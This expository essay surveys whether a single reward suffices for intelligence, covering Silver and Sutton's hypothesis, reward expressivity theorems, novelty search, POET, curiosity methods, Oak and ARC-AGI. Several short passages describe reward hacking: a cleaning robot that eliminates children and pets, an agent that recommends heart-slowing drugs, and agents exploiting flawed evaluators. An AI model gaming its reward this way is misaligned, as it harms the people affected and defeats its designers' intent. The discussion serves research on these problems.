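The systems described so far learned from human-written text or from rewards that people chose for particular tasks. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich enough world would need perception, language, social skill and general intelligence, so nobody would have to train these abilities separately. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, wrote the paper with Richard Sutton and others.

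### Squirrels, kitchens and pebbles

"Reward is Enough" first gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is not being hungry. To eat well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember the places. It also helps to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Each of these abilities brings in food, so none needs a reward of its own. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones. It would do better if it also understood conversation well enough to predict the next mess and could persuade children to be less messy.

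Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters little, because the world's difficulty makes intelligence necessary. Suppose an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. It could start by picking them up on a beach, but to collect many more, it would have to understand tides, use vehicles, get people to help and perhaps found a company.

"Reward Is Enough" also uses Go as an example. Researchers used to work on openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero was trained with a single reward, for winning, and learned all three as parts of one skill.

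On this view, transfer happens within one life. An animal that eats fruit meets a new tree every day, and may also face an injury or a drought. Nobody divides its experience into labelled tasks, but it does well only if what it learned earlier helps later. An agent whose income depended on both Go and chess would have one reward for both, much as AdA did for all its tasks in XLand. The hypothesis therefore fits the evidence that skills fail to transfer more because training is narrow than because the objective is fixed.

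Even if the best behaviour in a rich world would be intelligent, an agent might not be able to learn it. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, illustrates only that the best behaviour would be intelligent. Silver and colleagues conjecture that an agent could learn such behaviour, but they don't guarantee how fast. An agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles might have to take thousands of correct steps to found a company before it gained one extra pebble, and by acting at random it would almost never complete them. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from more than the reward itself, for example by predicting what it will observe or by watching others.

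The behaviour that earns the most reward may also be one that nobody wants. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that the kitchen robot could keep the room clean forever by destroying the utensils and getting rid of the pets, the children and their parents. A robot that managed this might be very intelligent, so the example doesn't refute the hypothesis. But it shows that a simple reward doesn't determine which abilities an agent develops or how it uses them. Designers can add penalties, but then the result depends partly on human intelligence, and Glukhov notes that a new toddler or parakeet may require new penalties.

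### The argument from evolution

The strongest support for the hypothesis comes from natural selection, which produced human minds by favouring whatever leaves more descendants, with no separate criterion for language or planning. Silver and colleagues describe reproductive success as one possible reward behind natural intelligence.

However, no animal receives reproductive success as a reward to learn from. A child learning to walk gets no signal about how many grandchildren it will have. It learns from pain, hunger, company and other signals that selection favored because they tended to help its ancestors reproduce. Evolution resembles an outer process that designs the learner and its rewards, while learning during life is an inner process. Silver and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that selection may explain a baby's brain and that learning from an internal reward may explain how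 it becomes an adult's.

It is unclear whether that internal reward is a single quantity. An animal must respond to pain at once but can go hungry for hours. Some brain regions seem to compare different goods on a common scale, but the relative values change with the body's needs, so food is worth more to a hungry animal.

People also don't aim at reproductive success. Many use contraception, and some choose celibacy. Selection for reproductive success produced minds with other goals, much as rewarding the CoinRun agents for reaching the coin taught them to run right. Evolution is therefore good evidence that a single criterion can lead to general intelligence, but not that the resulting minds will pursue that criterion.

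Selection also needs variation to work on. Herbert Roitblat's TechTalks essay *Building artificial intelligence* gives the example of a mouse in a cave, which will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. The right mutations would take a vast number of generations to accumulate, and even then the mouse's descendants might adapt to the cave in a different way.

Roitblat adds that some features of organisms may be by-products, and borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. In St Mark's in Venice, artists decorated the roughly triangular spaces between the arches, but those spaces exist because the architect chose arches, not because anyone wanted a place for decoration. If mathematical ability arose this way, selection for reproduction would still have produced it indirectly, but not because organisms needed mathematics.

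Billions of years of successful reproduction have also produced bacteria, oak trees and squirrels, but only one living species with human-like intelligence. Silver and colleagues expect different environments to bring out different abilities, such as echolocation in bats. That is reasonable, but it means a designer can't tell from the hypothesis which environment would produce a general intelligence, or how long it would take.

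### Does the hypothesis predict anything?

Roitblat mainly objects that Silver and colleagues' argument is circular. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that achievement by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

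This criticism of the definitions is fair, but the hypothesis also makes a claim that could be false. It implies that agents will develop abilities that nobody rewarded separately. AlphaZero did so when it learned to protect its king, although only the result of the game earned reward. MuZero failed to do so in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored zero. The general claim is very hard to test because a defender can always blame an agent's failure on a poor learning algorithm or too simple a world. A proper test would require naming the world, the learning method and the expected abilities before training.

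Roitblat also objects that AlphaZero owed much of its success to its designers, who gave it the rules, a suitable way to represent the board and a method of search. It could not have learned Monopoly. According to Roitblat, a general intelligence would have to work out its own way of representing a problem, and reward can only select among the options a system already has. The last claim is too strong, because a system can combine simple options in new ways, as AlphaGo Zero did. But the objection shows that "enough" can only mean that no other objective is needed. An agent still needs a suitable design, and *Reward is enough* makes no claim about that design.

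### Goals that no reward can express

Sutton's much earlier reward hypothesis holds that a reward can express any goal, while Silver and colleagues claim that pursuing almost any one reward could produce intelligence. Their claim could be true even if a reward can't express some goals. But whether a reward can express human goals matters to anyone who wants a machine to pursue them.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks can't be captured by the standard kind of reward, which depends only on the current state and action. In one of their examples, in essence, an agent passes through two rooms and presses a left or right button in each. It should press left in one room and right in the other, in either order. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b in the first room, and c and d in the second.

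| Buttons pressed | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | Yes | a + d |
| Right, then left | Yes | b + c |
| Left, then left | No | a + c |
| Right, then right | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore cannot choose numbers that make both acceptable totals higher than both unacceptable ones.

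This problem is easy to fix if the agent's state in the second room includes which button it pressed in the first, because the designer can then reward it for pressing the other one. So the problem comes from a reward that ignores the past, not from the use of a single number. But remembering every choice soon becomes impractical, since after 20 such rooms there are over a million possible histories.

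Abel and colleagues also show that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them. This result is more worrying for a general agent, because its designer may need to know in advance where it will act.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible futures, including gambles between them. They prove that a reward based only on the latest step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

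| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two futures, one is better or they are equally good | Valuing both justice and mercy, with no way to rank them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better | Saving time while keeping average risk below a limit |
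| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing even the smallest chance of a death, whatever the gain |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Pressing different buttons in the two rooms |

Independence is the least obvious of these. Suppose a taxi company wants to save as much time as possible while keeping average risk per trip at 1 unit or less. Route A saves 5 minutes with no risk. Route B saves 10 minutes with 2 units of risk, so the company has to choose A. Now suppose half of all trips are cancelled at random, with no time saved and no risk. Route B then averages 5 minutes and 1 unit of risk, which is within the limit, while route A averages 2.5 minutes, so the company now prefers B. No single score for each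 outcome can produce both choices, because if A scores higher than B, A's average score is still higher when both are equally likely to be cancelled.

If the reward may depend on the entire past, the first four conditions are enough to guarantee that some reward expresses the goals. Anyone who claims that no reward can capture life's goals must therefore reject at least one of them. Completeness is the easiest to reject, because Zachary Lipton's question about how many years of life a leg is worth may have no answer.

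Psychologists have shown that people's choices often break such conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that their theorem assumes only that the goal is rational. This reply works for slips and biases, but less well for a person who has thought hard about two values and still can't rank them.

### Several values in one number

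Researchers who give agents several separate rewards raise a more practical objection. Designers usually combine values such as speed and comfort in a weighted sum, and this can rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose a self-driving car has three possible policies. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and the third scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced policy best.

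The designer could solve this by multiplying the two scores, which gives the balanced policy 16 and the others 0. But this requires the totals for the whole trip, so the agent receives its reward only at the end, which makes learning harder.

Priorities also change. If fuel becomes expensive, an agent trained on one combined reward has no record of how much of its past reward came from saving fuel. An agent that tracked time, comfort and fuel separately could change the weights and switch policy at once, as the corridor agent with successor features went left as soon as the reward moved. This is a good reason to design agents with several rewards, but it doesn't refute Silver and colleagues. In a world where fuel prices changed often, an agent with a single reward might learn to track fuel because doing so would increase its reward.

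### Uses that nobody can list

In 2022 Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that AI of the present kind cannot reach general intelligence. They reasoned that nobody can list in advance all the uses of an object. A screwdriver can open a paint tin, wedge a door or scrape putty from a window, and its other uses depend on what else is around and what someone is trying to do. Organisms find such uses all the time, but Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman concluded that algorithms cannot.

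It is plausible that no complete list of an object's uses exists, but a program doesn't need one to discover new uses. The rules of chess don't list good plans, yet AlphaZero found many. Twenty-six letters are enough to write sentences that nobody foresaw. Similarly, an agent with a fixed set of movements could discover a new use for a screwdriver by trying it or by reasoning about its shape. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents do this well. AdA, for example, failed at its one tool-use task.

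Glukhov makes a related point about people who start innovative businesses. They can't calculate beforehand what their venture will earn, and the rules of the economy keep changing as people renegotiate them. But an agent trained on reward can learn from the reward it receives afterwards without knowing it beforehand. The more serious difficulty, which Glukhov also mentions, is that a person may start only a few businesses in a lifetime, too few to learn by trial and error which decisions were good and which were merely lucky. People therefore rely on rules of thumb, customs and habits.

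Organisms also choose their own goals, and a new use for an object often comes with a new goal. A reward-driven agent can set itself smaller goals along the way, but some researchers want machines to invent their own problems without any outside reward.

### Three ways to lack a score

People who say that real life has no score may mean that no objective exists. A couple may be unable to say whether they would rather have children or travel, even after years of discussion. They may have no ranking between the two, in which case more data about them would not reveal one.

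More often, people do have preferences but can't write them down. Most people can say which of two jokes is funnier, even though few could define a funny joke, and a reward model can learn from many such judgements. Silver and colleagues allow for this by including people's ratings and comments among the possible sources of reward. A system may learn to exploit flaws in the resulting score, but the score still reflects preferences people actually have.

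Some objectives are easy to write down but slow to measure. "The share of patients alive after ten years" is a clear score for a cancer treatment, but an agent that had to wait ten years for each reward would learn almost nothing. Researchers therefore use quicker signs, such as whether a tumour shrinks, which may not predict survival. The same problem affects any training on long projects, even when people agree on the goal.

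Of these three problems, only the lack of an objective limits training on reward in principle. Better ways of asking people could help when they can't write down their preferences, and better predictions or simulations could help when measurements are slow. Lipton's example of the doctor is persuasive partly because the doctor faces all three problems at once.

### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton set out a plan for getting more rewards from the world itself. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes that paper's central idea as a shift from learning only from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations.

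Silver and Sutton's paper calls for rewards grounded in consequences. A person who rates a chatbot's cake recipe usually hasn't baked it, so the rating reflects what the person already believes about cakes. A grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake. For broader goals, they suggest that a network could turn a user's request into a reward. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the network could adjust the combination if the user is unhappy with the results.

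This would help most where people can't write down what they want but can recognise it when they get it. It would also let a system find methods that human raters would have dismissed. It would help less where results are slow to appear, since a fitness plan can take decades to affect health. A measured consequence can also mislead as badly as a rating. For example, an agent rewarded for a low heart rate could recommend drugs that slow the heart.

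Sutton made the case again in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China. *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026) reports that he said language models cannot judge their own behaviour because they have no goal or reward. An agent that learns from experience gets feedback on its behaviour from its surroundings, and produces new data as it improves. His remark about goals fits models trained only to predict text, but developers now also train most leading models on rewards.

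Sutton's proposed design, Oak, would learn only from its actions, observations and rewards, with no built-in knowledge, even of three-dimensional space. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports that Sutton admits nobody can build it yet and says AGI might take another 5, 10 or 20 years. Constantin reported that Sutton's company, Oak Lab, wants its system to learn in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

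### Can a model trained on human data discover anything?

Sutton also argued in 2026 that generative AI trained only on examples cannot make real discoveries. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real*, he holds that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the good ones, as evolution and the scientific method both do. A language model can produce variations, but if nothing tests them, good new ideas get lost among the bad ones.

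Sutton limits his argument to systems that cannot evaluate their results. He accepts that AlphaGo, AlphaFold, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming assistant Claude Code are capable of true discovery, because each has some way of doing so. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) accepts the core of the argument but replies that Sutton's own examples undercut his verdict on language models, since Claude Code runs on one. Once a model can run its code or check a proof, it can evaluate its results too. Systems built on language models have since settled famous open problems in mathematics.

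AlphaFold also fits Sutton's argument poorly because it learned mainly from known protein structures, without reinforcement learning, yet it predicts structures that nobody has measured. So learning from examples can produce new knowledge when the examples reveal a pattern that extends beyond them. A model can also do some evaluation itself, since recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. But its evaluations then depend on its training data and may fail on ideas that are truly new. The Decoder notes that it is still unclear how far discovery systems can go beyond games, programming and other fields with clear tests.

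Sutton also complains that language models don't learn on the job. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, summarized Sutton as predicting that agents which learn continually will make language models obsolete. Patel also raised the opposing view that language models might serve as a foundation for such agents.

The history of Go partly supports both views, since AlphaGo started from human games but AlphaGo Zero did better without them. However, a Go program that plays at random still wins some of its games against itself, so it has something to learn from. An agent that typed at random would almost never write a working program or a useful medical report, so it would earn almost no reward to learn from. Language models already succeed at such tasks some of the time, which gives them some reward to learn from.

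## Can a machine learn without being told what to aim for?

An agent that almost never succeeds by chance has no reward to learn from, and rewarding partial success can lead it to behavior that never achieves the goal. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have therefore tried rewarding agents for doing or learning something new, in the hope that they would develop useful skills as a result.

### A maze where heading for the goal fails

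*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. The robot senses nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal, and a small neural network steers it. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of 250 networks, lets each one steer for a fixed time, and copies the high scorers with random changes.

The ordinary score is a constant minus the straight-line distance between the robot and the goal when time runs out. The maze has dead ends close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one scores well. A robot that sets off along the real route ends up further away and scores worse, so selection removes it. Researchers call such a score deceptive.

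Novelty search ignores the distance to the goal. It keeps an archive of places where earlier robots ended up, and gives each new robot the score

novelty = average squared distance to the k nearest endings

among the archive and the current population. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores 3, and one that stops 10 units from all three scores 100. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

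| Maze | Score for ending near the goal | Score for novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, scoring robots by their distance to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. Novelty search worked because once robots had stopped in all the easy places, a new robot could score well only by getting past more walls. Novelty search also failed when the outer walls were removed, because robots could keep reaching new places by wandering into empty space.

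Other researchers later got similar results. In the hardest maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), search by distance to the goal failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. Lehman and Stanley also evolved two-legged walking robots. Novelty search first rewarded the robots for falling over in new ways and, once those ran out, for staying up. Robots evolved this way walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for those selected for distance.

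The length of the route through the maze would have been a better score than straight-line distance, but only someone who already knew the route could calculate it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the harder the goal, the less a score for getting closer helps identify the early steps that lead there. That is plausible for problems like inventing a computer, where the necessary earlier inventions looked nothing like one. But it doesn't follow that the search must reward novelty explicitly. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports competitive results in the same mazes with an objective function that doesn't define novelty. Varied behaviour emerged from the design of the environment and the objective.

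### Inventing the problems as well

Novelty search explores a maze that somebody built. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, had a program create the problems too. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. It starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. It makes new courses by randomly changing existing ones. It keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and gives priority to the most unusual.
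2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries the walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another one does better.

The third step can help in unexpected ways. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it, training on a course with small stumps, had to stand up to jump over them. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker scored 309 with the same amount of training.

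To test whether POET's indirect route was necessary, Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on each. Success required a score of 230, but the best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, because falling lost them 100 points. Training on a series of gradually harder courses that led straight to the target also failed when the target was more difficult.

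These comparisons favour POET, because the researchers tested the other methods only on courses POET had already solved. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to any particular problem someone has in mind. In a fairer test, they switched off the third step, transfer between courses, and let POET choose its own courses as before. It then solved none in the most difficult category.

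POET invents new courses, but its reward never changes. Every walker is rewarded for moving forward, with small penalties for tilting and effort. Wang and colleagues argue that a truly open-ended process would eventually have to change the reward as well. They add that endless practice at a fixed task such as Go, against better opponents, would never produce a machine that writes poetry. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes a later version, reports that the original also struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

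### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity methods reward an agent for experiences it can't yet predict. A network predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the reward is the size of the error:

curiosity reward = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

As the agent explores a place, the network's predictions improve and the reward shrinks, so the agent moves on. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this kind of reward in 1991, and *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) revived interest in it.

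In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, without giving them any points or telling them when a game had ended. The best version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. Dying sent it back to the start, which it could already predict, so it learned to stay alive. When curious agents controlled both sides in the table-tennis game Pong, the rallies became so long that the emulator running the game malfunctioned.

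Curiosity probably works well in games because designers reward progress with new things to see. In games where new sights and points don't go together, a curious agent can do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues also found some transfer between levels of Mario: an agent that had explored the first level learned to explore the second faster. It had more trouble with the third, which is set at night. Training on the first level helped there only if its network made predictions from features related to what the agent could control.

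Curiosity can also help an agent reach a goal that people have set. In a maze with nine rooms and a reward only in the last, an agent trained on that reward alone never found it. With curiosity added, the agent typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and let the agent change the channel. Each change brought up an unpredictable picture, so the agent's prediction error never went away, and learning slowed drastically.

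This is the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its first proposed solution to Schmidhuber's early work. The solution is to reward learning progress, meaning a fall in the error, instead of the error itself. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use the formula

learning-progress reward = expected log error before the last update − log error now

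The difference is easy to see with made-up numbers:

| What the agent observes | Error before the update | Error now | Curiosity reward | Learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar room | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A new room | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.69 |
| The noisy television | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The curious agent stays with the television, while the other goes to the new room. In practice, individual errors vary a lot, so comparing two of them can suggest that the network got worse when it improved. Hou and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate what the error would have been on average before the update.

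In one test, a car exploring a hilly track had an extra control that only replaced its view with random numbers. When rewarded for learning progress, the car reached 67% of the possible combinations of position and speed, compared with 61% for the next-best method. One older curiosity method reached 13%, down from 91% without the extra control. Without the noise, however, four other methods explored more than learning progress did. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game in which MuZero scored zero, an agent rewarded for learning progress scored some points within 20 million steps, while a well-known curiosity method took about 50 million.

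Rewarding learning progress also has a weakness, because a task that is too difficult for the agent produces no progress at first and so earns no more reward than noise. A beginner learns nothing from a page of advanced calculus or a page of random letters, but would miss a lot by giving up on the calculus for good. A sequence of easier tasks can help, which is one reason to combine learning progress with a method like POET.

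### An agent that sets its own subtasks

Richard Sutton's proposed design, Oak, would also have the agent create problems for itself, but as a way to organise its skills. According to NeurIPS' abstract of his 2025 talk, it would do this in five steps. For a household robot, they might look like this:

1. The robot constructs a feature, such as one that is on whenever a door is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of turning that feature on.
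3. It learns an option, which is a policy for the subtask together with a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be afterwards and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with such models, so that it can consider "open the door, then cross the hall" without working out each movement of its arm.

New skills give the robot new experiences, from which it can construct more features. All the parts keep learning, so the design depends on a solution to catastrophic forgetting. The agent in Oak would invent its own subtasks, but its overall reward would still come from outside.

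Oak is still mostly a plan. Researchers have tested some of its components on small problems, but nobody has built the whole system. The blogger galtay, who summarised an earlier version of the talk, thought Sutton seemed excited by ideas that were not yet fully worked out. Sutton presented the design again at MIT in May 2026, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*. In July, he and Khurram Javed left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton describes current deep learning as "weak and inefficient" and calls for fundamentally new ideas.

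### What "open-ended" means

POET's creators hoped for a process that would keep producing new and interesting things without limit. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) makes this hope precise by defining a system as open-ended for a particular observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable.

The observer watches what the system produces and tries to predict what will come later. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the item produced at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The two conditions are:

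- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** for any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Novelty means that something harder to predict will always come later, and learnability means that watching for longer always helps the observer predict what comes next. A television showing random noise lacks novelty, because once the observer has learned that every picture is equally likely, nothing harder to predict ever comes. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it lacks learnability, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

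Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from them and a far more intelligent alien might not find them new. It can also depend on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues count AdA, the agent trained on billions of tasks in XLand, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which its new abilities began to level off. They say POET would also stop being open-ended once its walkers could handle every terrain its settings allow. Language models trained on a fixed collection of text aren't open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything in the collection.

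Hughes and colleagues, like Sutton, see discovery as a cycle of proposing ideas and testing them. They argue that superhuman intelligence needs open-endedness because a machine that outperformed people at a wide range of tasks would also have to make discoveries. It could in principle learn to do this from a fixed dataset, but people rarely record how they arrived at a discovery, and what counts as new changes as discoveries accumulate.

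This is a good argument against relying only on a fixed dataset, but not against a fixed objective. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which trained to win at Go. During training, it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. Its objective stayed the same while its opponent, a copy of itself, kept improving. Hughes and colleagues blame AlphaGo's narrowness on the game, since self-play at Go can't lead to discoveries that combine ideas from different sciences.

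### Language models that propose tasks and programs

Earlier methods had trouble telling interesting novelty from trivial novelty. Hughes and colleagues suggest using language models for this, because these models have learned from human writing what people find interesting. A model can propose variations on an idea and help choose among them.

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, was an early example. A language model proposed its next task, wrote a program to carry it out, revised the program if it failed, and saved working programs to reuse later. In Eureka, a language model wrote and improved reward functions for simulated robots. In FunSearch, a language model wrote programs that led to new results in mathematics.

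All of these systems needed a way to tell whether a proposal worked. FunSearch ran and scored each program automatically, so it didn't matter if the language model was wrong most of the time. Eureka tested each reward function by using it to train a robot in a simulator, then measuring how well the robot did the actual task. Hughes and colleagues noted in 2024 that these were specific applications, and that nobody had worked out how to evolve programs this way in general.

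More recent projects have reduced the need for people to write tasks, but they still need an evaluator. In SIMA 2's training, for example, Gemini can suggest the tasks, but it also has to score the attempts. This works in games that have no convenient score, but the agent learns to do whatever Gemini scores highly, even when the score is wrong. A program that checks mathematical proofs is much harder to exploit, but it checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem was worth proving.

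Sutton and Javed, who want agents to learn from their own experience, object to this approach and called synthetic data "a big mistake" in an interview with Sequoia Capital. Their objection is stronger when a model only produces text for another model to imitate. When an agent attempts a proposed task in a game, or a computer runs a proposed program, the result is also a kind of experience.

### Are these fixed objectives after all?

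The obvious objection to all these methods is that they replace one fixed objective with another. Someone wrote the formula for novelty before training began, and nothing the robots learn can change it. The same is true of the formulas for curiosity and learning progress.

| Method | What it maximises | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Distance from earlier behaviour | Which aspects of behaviour count |
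| POET | Progress along each course | The walking reward, the types of obstacle and the acceptable difficulty |
| Curiosity | Prediction error | Which features to predict |
| Learning progress | The fall in prediction error | What to predict and how often to compare |
| Oak | A reward from outside, and success at its own subtasks | The outside reward and the rules for creating subtasks |

The objection is correct, but it weakens the case against fixed objectives more than the case for these methods. A fixed formula can reward different behaviour at different times. For example, a novelty score is high for the first robot to stop in a corner of the maze and almost zero for the hundredth. Researchers can therefore stop specifying a destination and still use a fixed objective. People may be similar, since Hou and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that human explorers also track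 their learning progress.

In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, the description of a robot's behavior had to preserve the important differences but didn't have to be precise. They admit that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain". When they described each robot by its distance from the goal instead of its position, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in very different places could look the same. But it hardly mattered whether they recorded the robot's position once or 200 times during a run. Novelty search solved the maze even when they divided it into just 16 squares and ignored differences within each square, although it took about three times as long.

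Deciding what is worth learning is harder. Lehman and Stanley point out that a robot could go on forever finding slightly different places to stop, each new but of no interest to anyone. The definition by Hughes and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it lets the observer choose how to measure prediction errors, and that choice determines what counts as interesting. They also warn that an open-ended system might keep producing obscure theorems or useless proteins, and that nobody knows how to steer one reliably without making it less open-ended.

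### Beside ordinary training

By 2026, training on novelty, curiosity or learning progress alone had produced systems that explored mazes and video games well, and a few that could walk in simulation. None could handle nearly as wide a variety of tasks as a language model trained on text and then on rewards. In 2025, Hou and colleagues were still testing on mazes and Atari games, and described exploring reliably in the presence of noise as an open problem.

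The methods have been more useful when added to ordinary rewards. Burda and colleagues added a curiosity reward to five Atari games with rare rewards, and scores improved in four of them. Lehman and Stanley suggested using novelty search to find a rough solution and an ordinary objective to refine it, since novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one.

Automatic task selection has had the most success at large scale. AdA relied heavily on focusing on tasks at the edge of its ability, which is close to POET's rule for choosing courses. But each of AdA's tasks still had an ordinary reward, and people had designed the world the tasks came from.

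## How well do current systems work when the goal is unstated or hard to score?

A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but the same isn't true of a machine. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that designers can reach almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. Comparing how well a person and a machine play doesn't account for how much practice each had. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to master chess, while a person who played ten games a day for ten years would play about 36,500.

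Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The measure has to account for how much the designers built in, how much practice the system had, how wide a range of tasks it can learn, and how far those tasks differ from anything it has encountered before. He used the same idea to answer an old complaint that critics stop saying a task requires intelligence once a computer can do it. He thought the critics have a point, because the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who built it. He accepted that performance on the task is the right measure when people want a system for only that task.

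*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is one sign of it. Which resource a test counts also matters. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy on Chollet's test differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency when their costs were compared.

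That test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. Leading models now solve 98.5%, and over 90% of a harder set from 2025, ARC-AGI-2. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, suspects that some of this skill also comes from training on similar puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the numbers used in the puzzle files, although the prompt never mentioned those numbers. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train a model on them.

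### Games without instructions

The foundation's newer test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. It launched in March, and ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The prompt contains an instruction to win and a list of available actions, but no explanation of what the actions do or what counts as winning.

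Each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, then presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. In one game, the player has to find out that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects can collide or that one shape can be inside another. They treated two games as too similar if one program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate programs. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

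An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes:

level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)²

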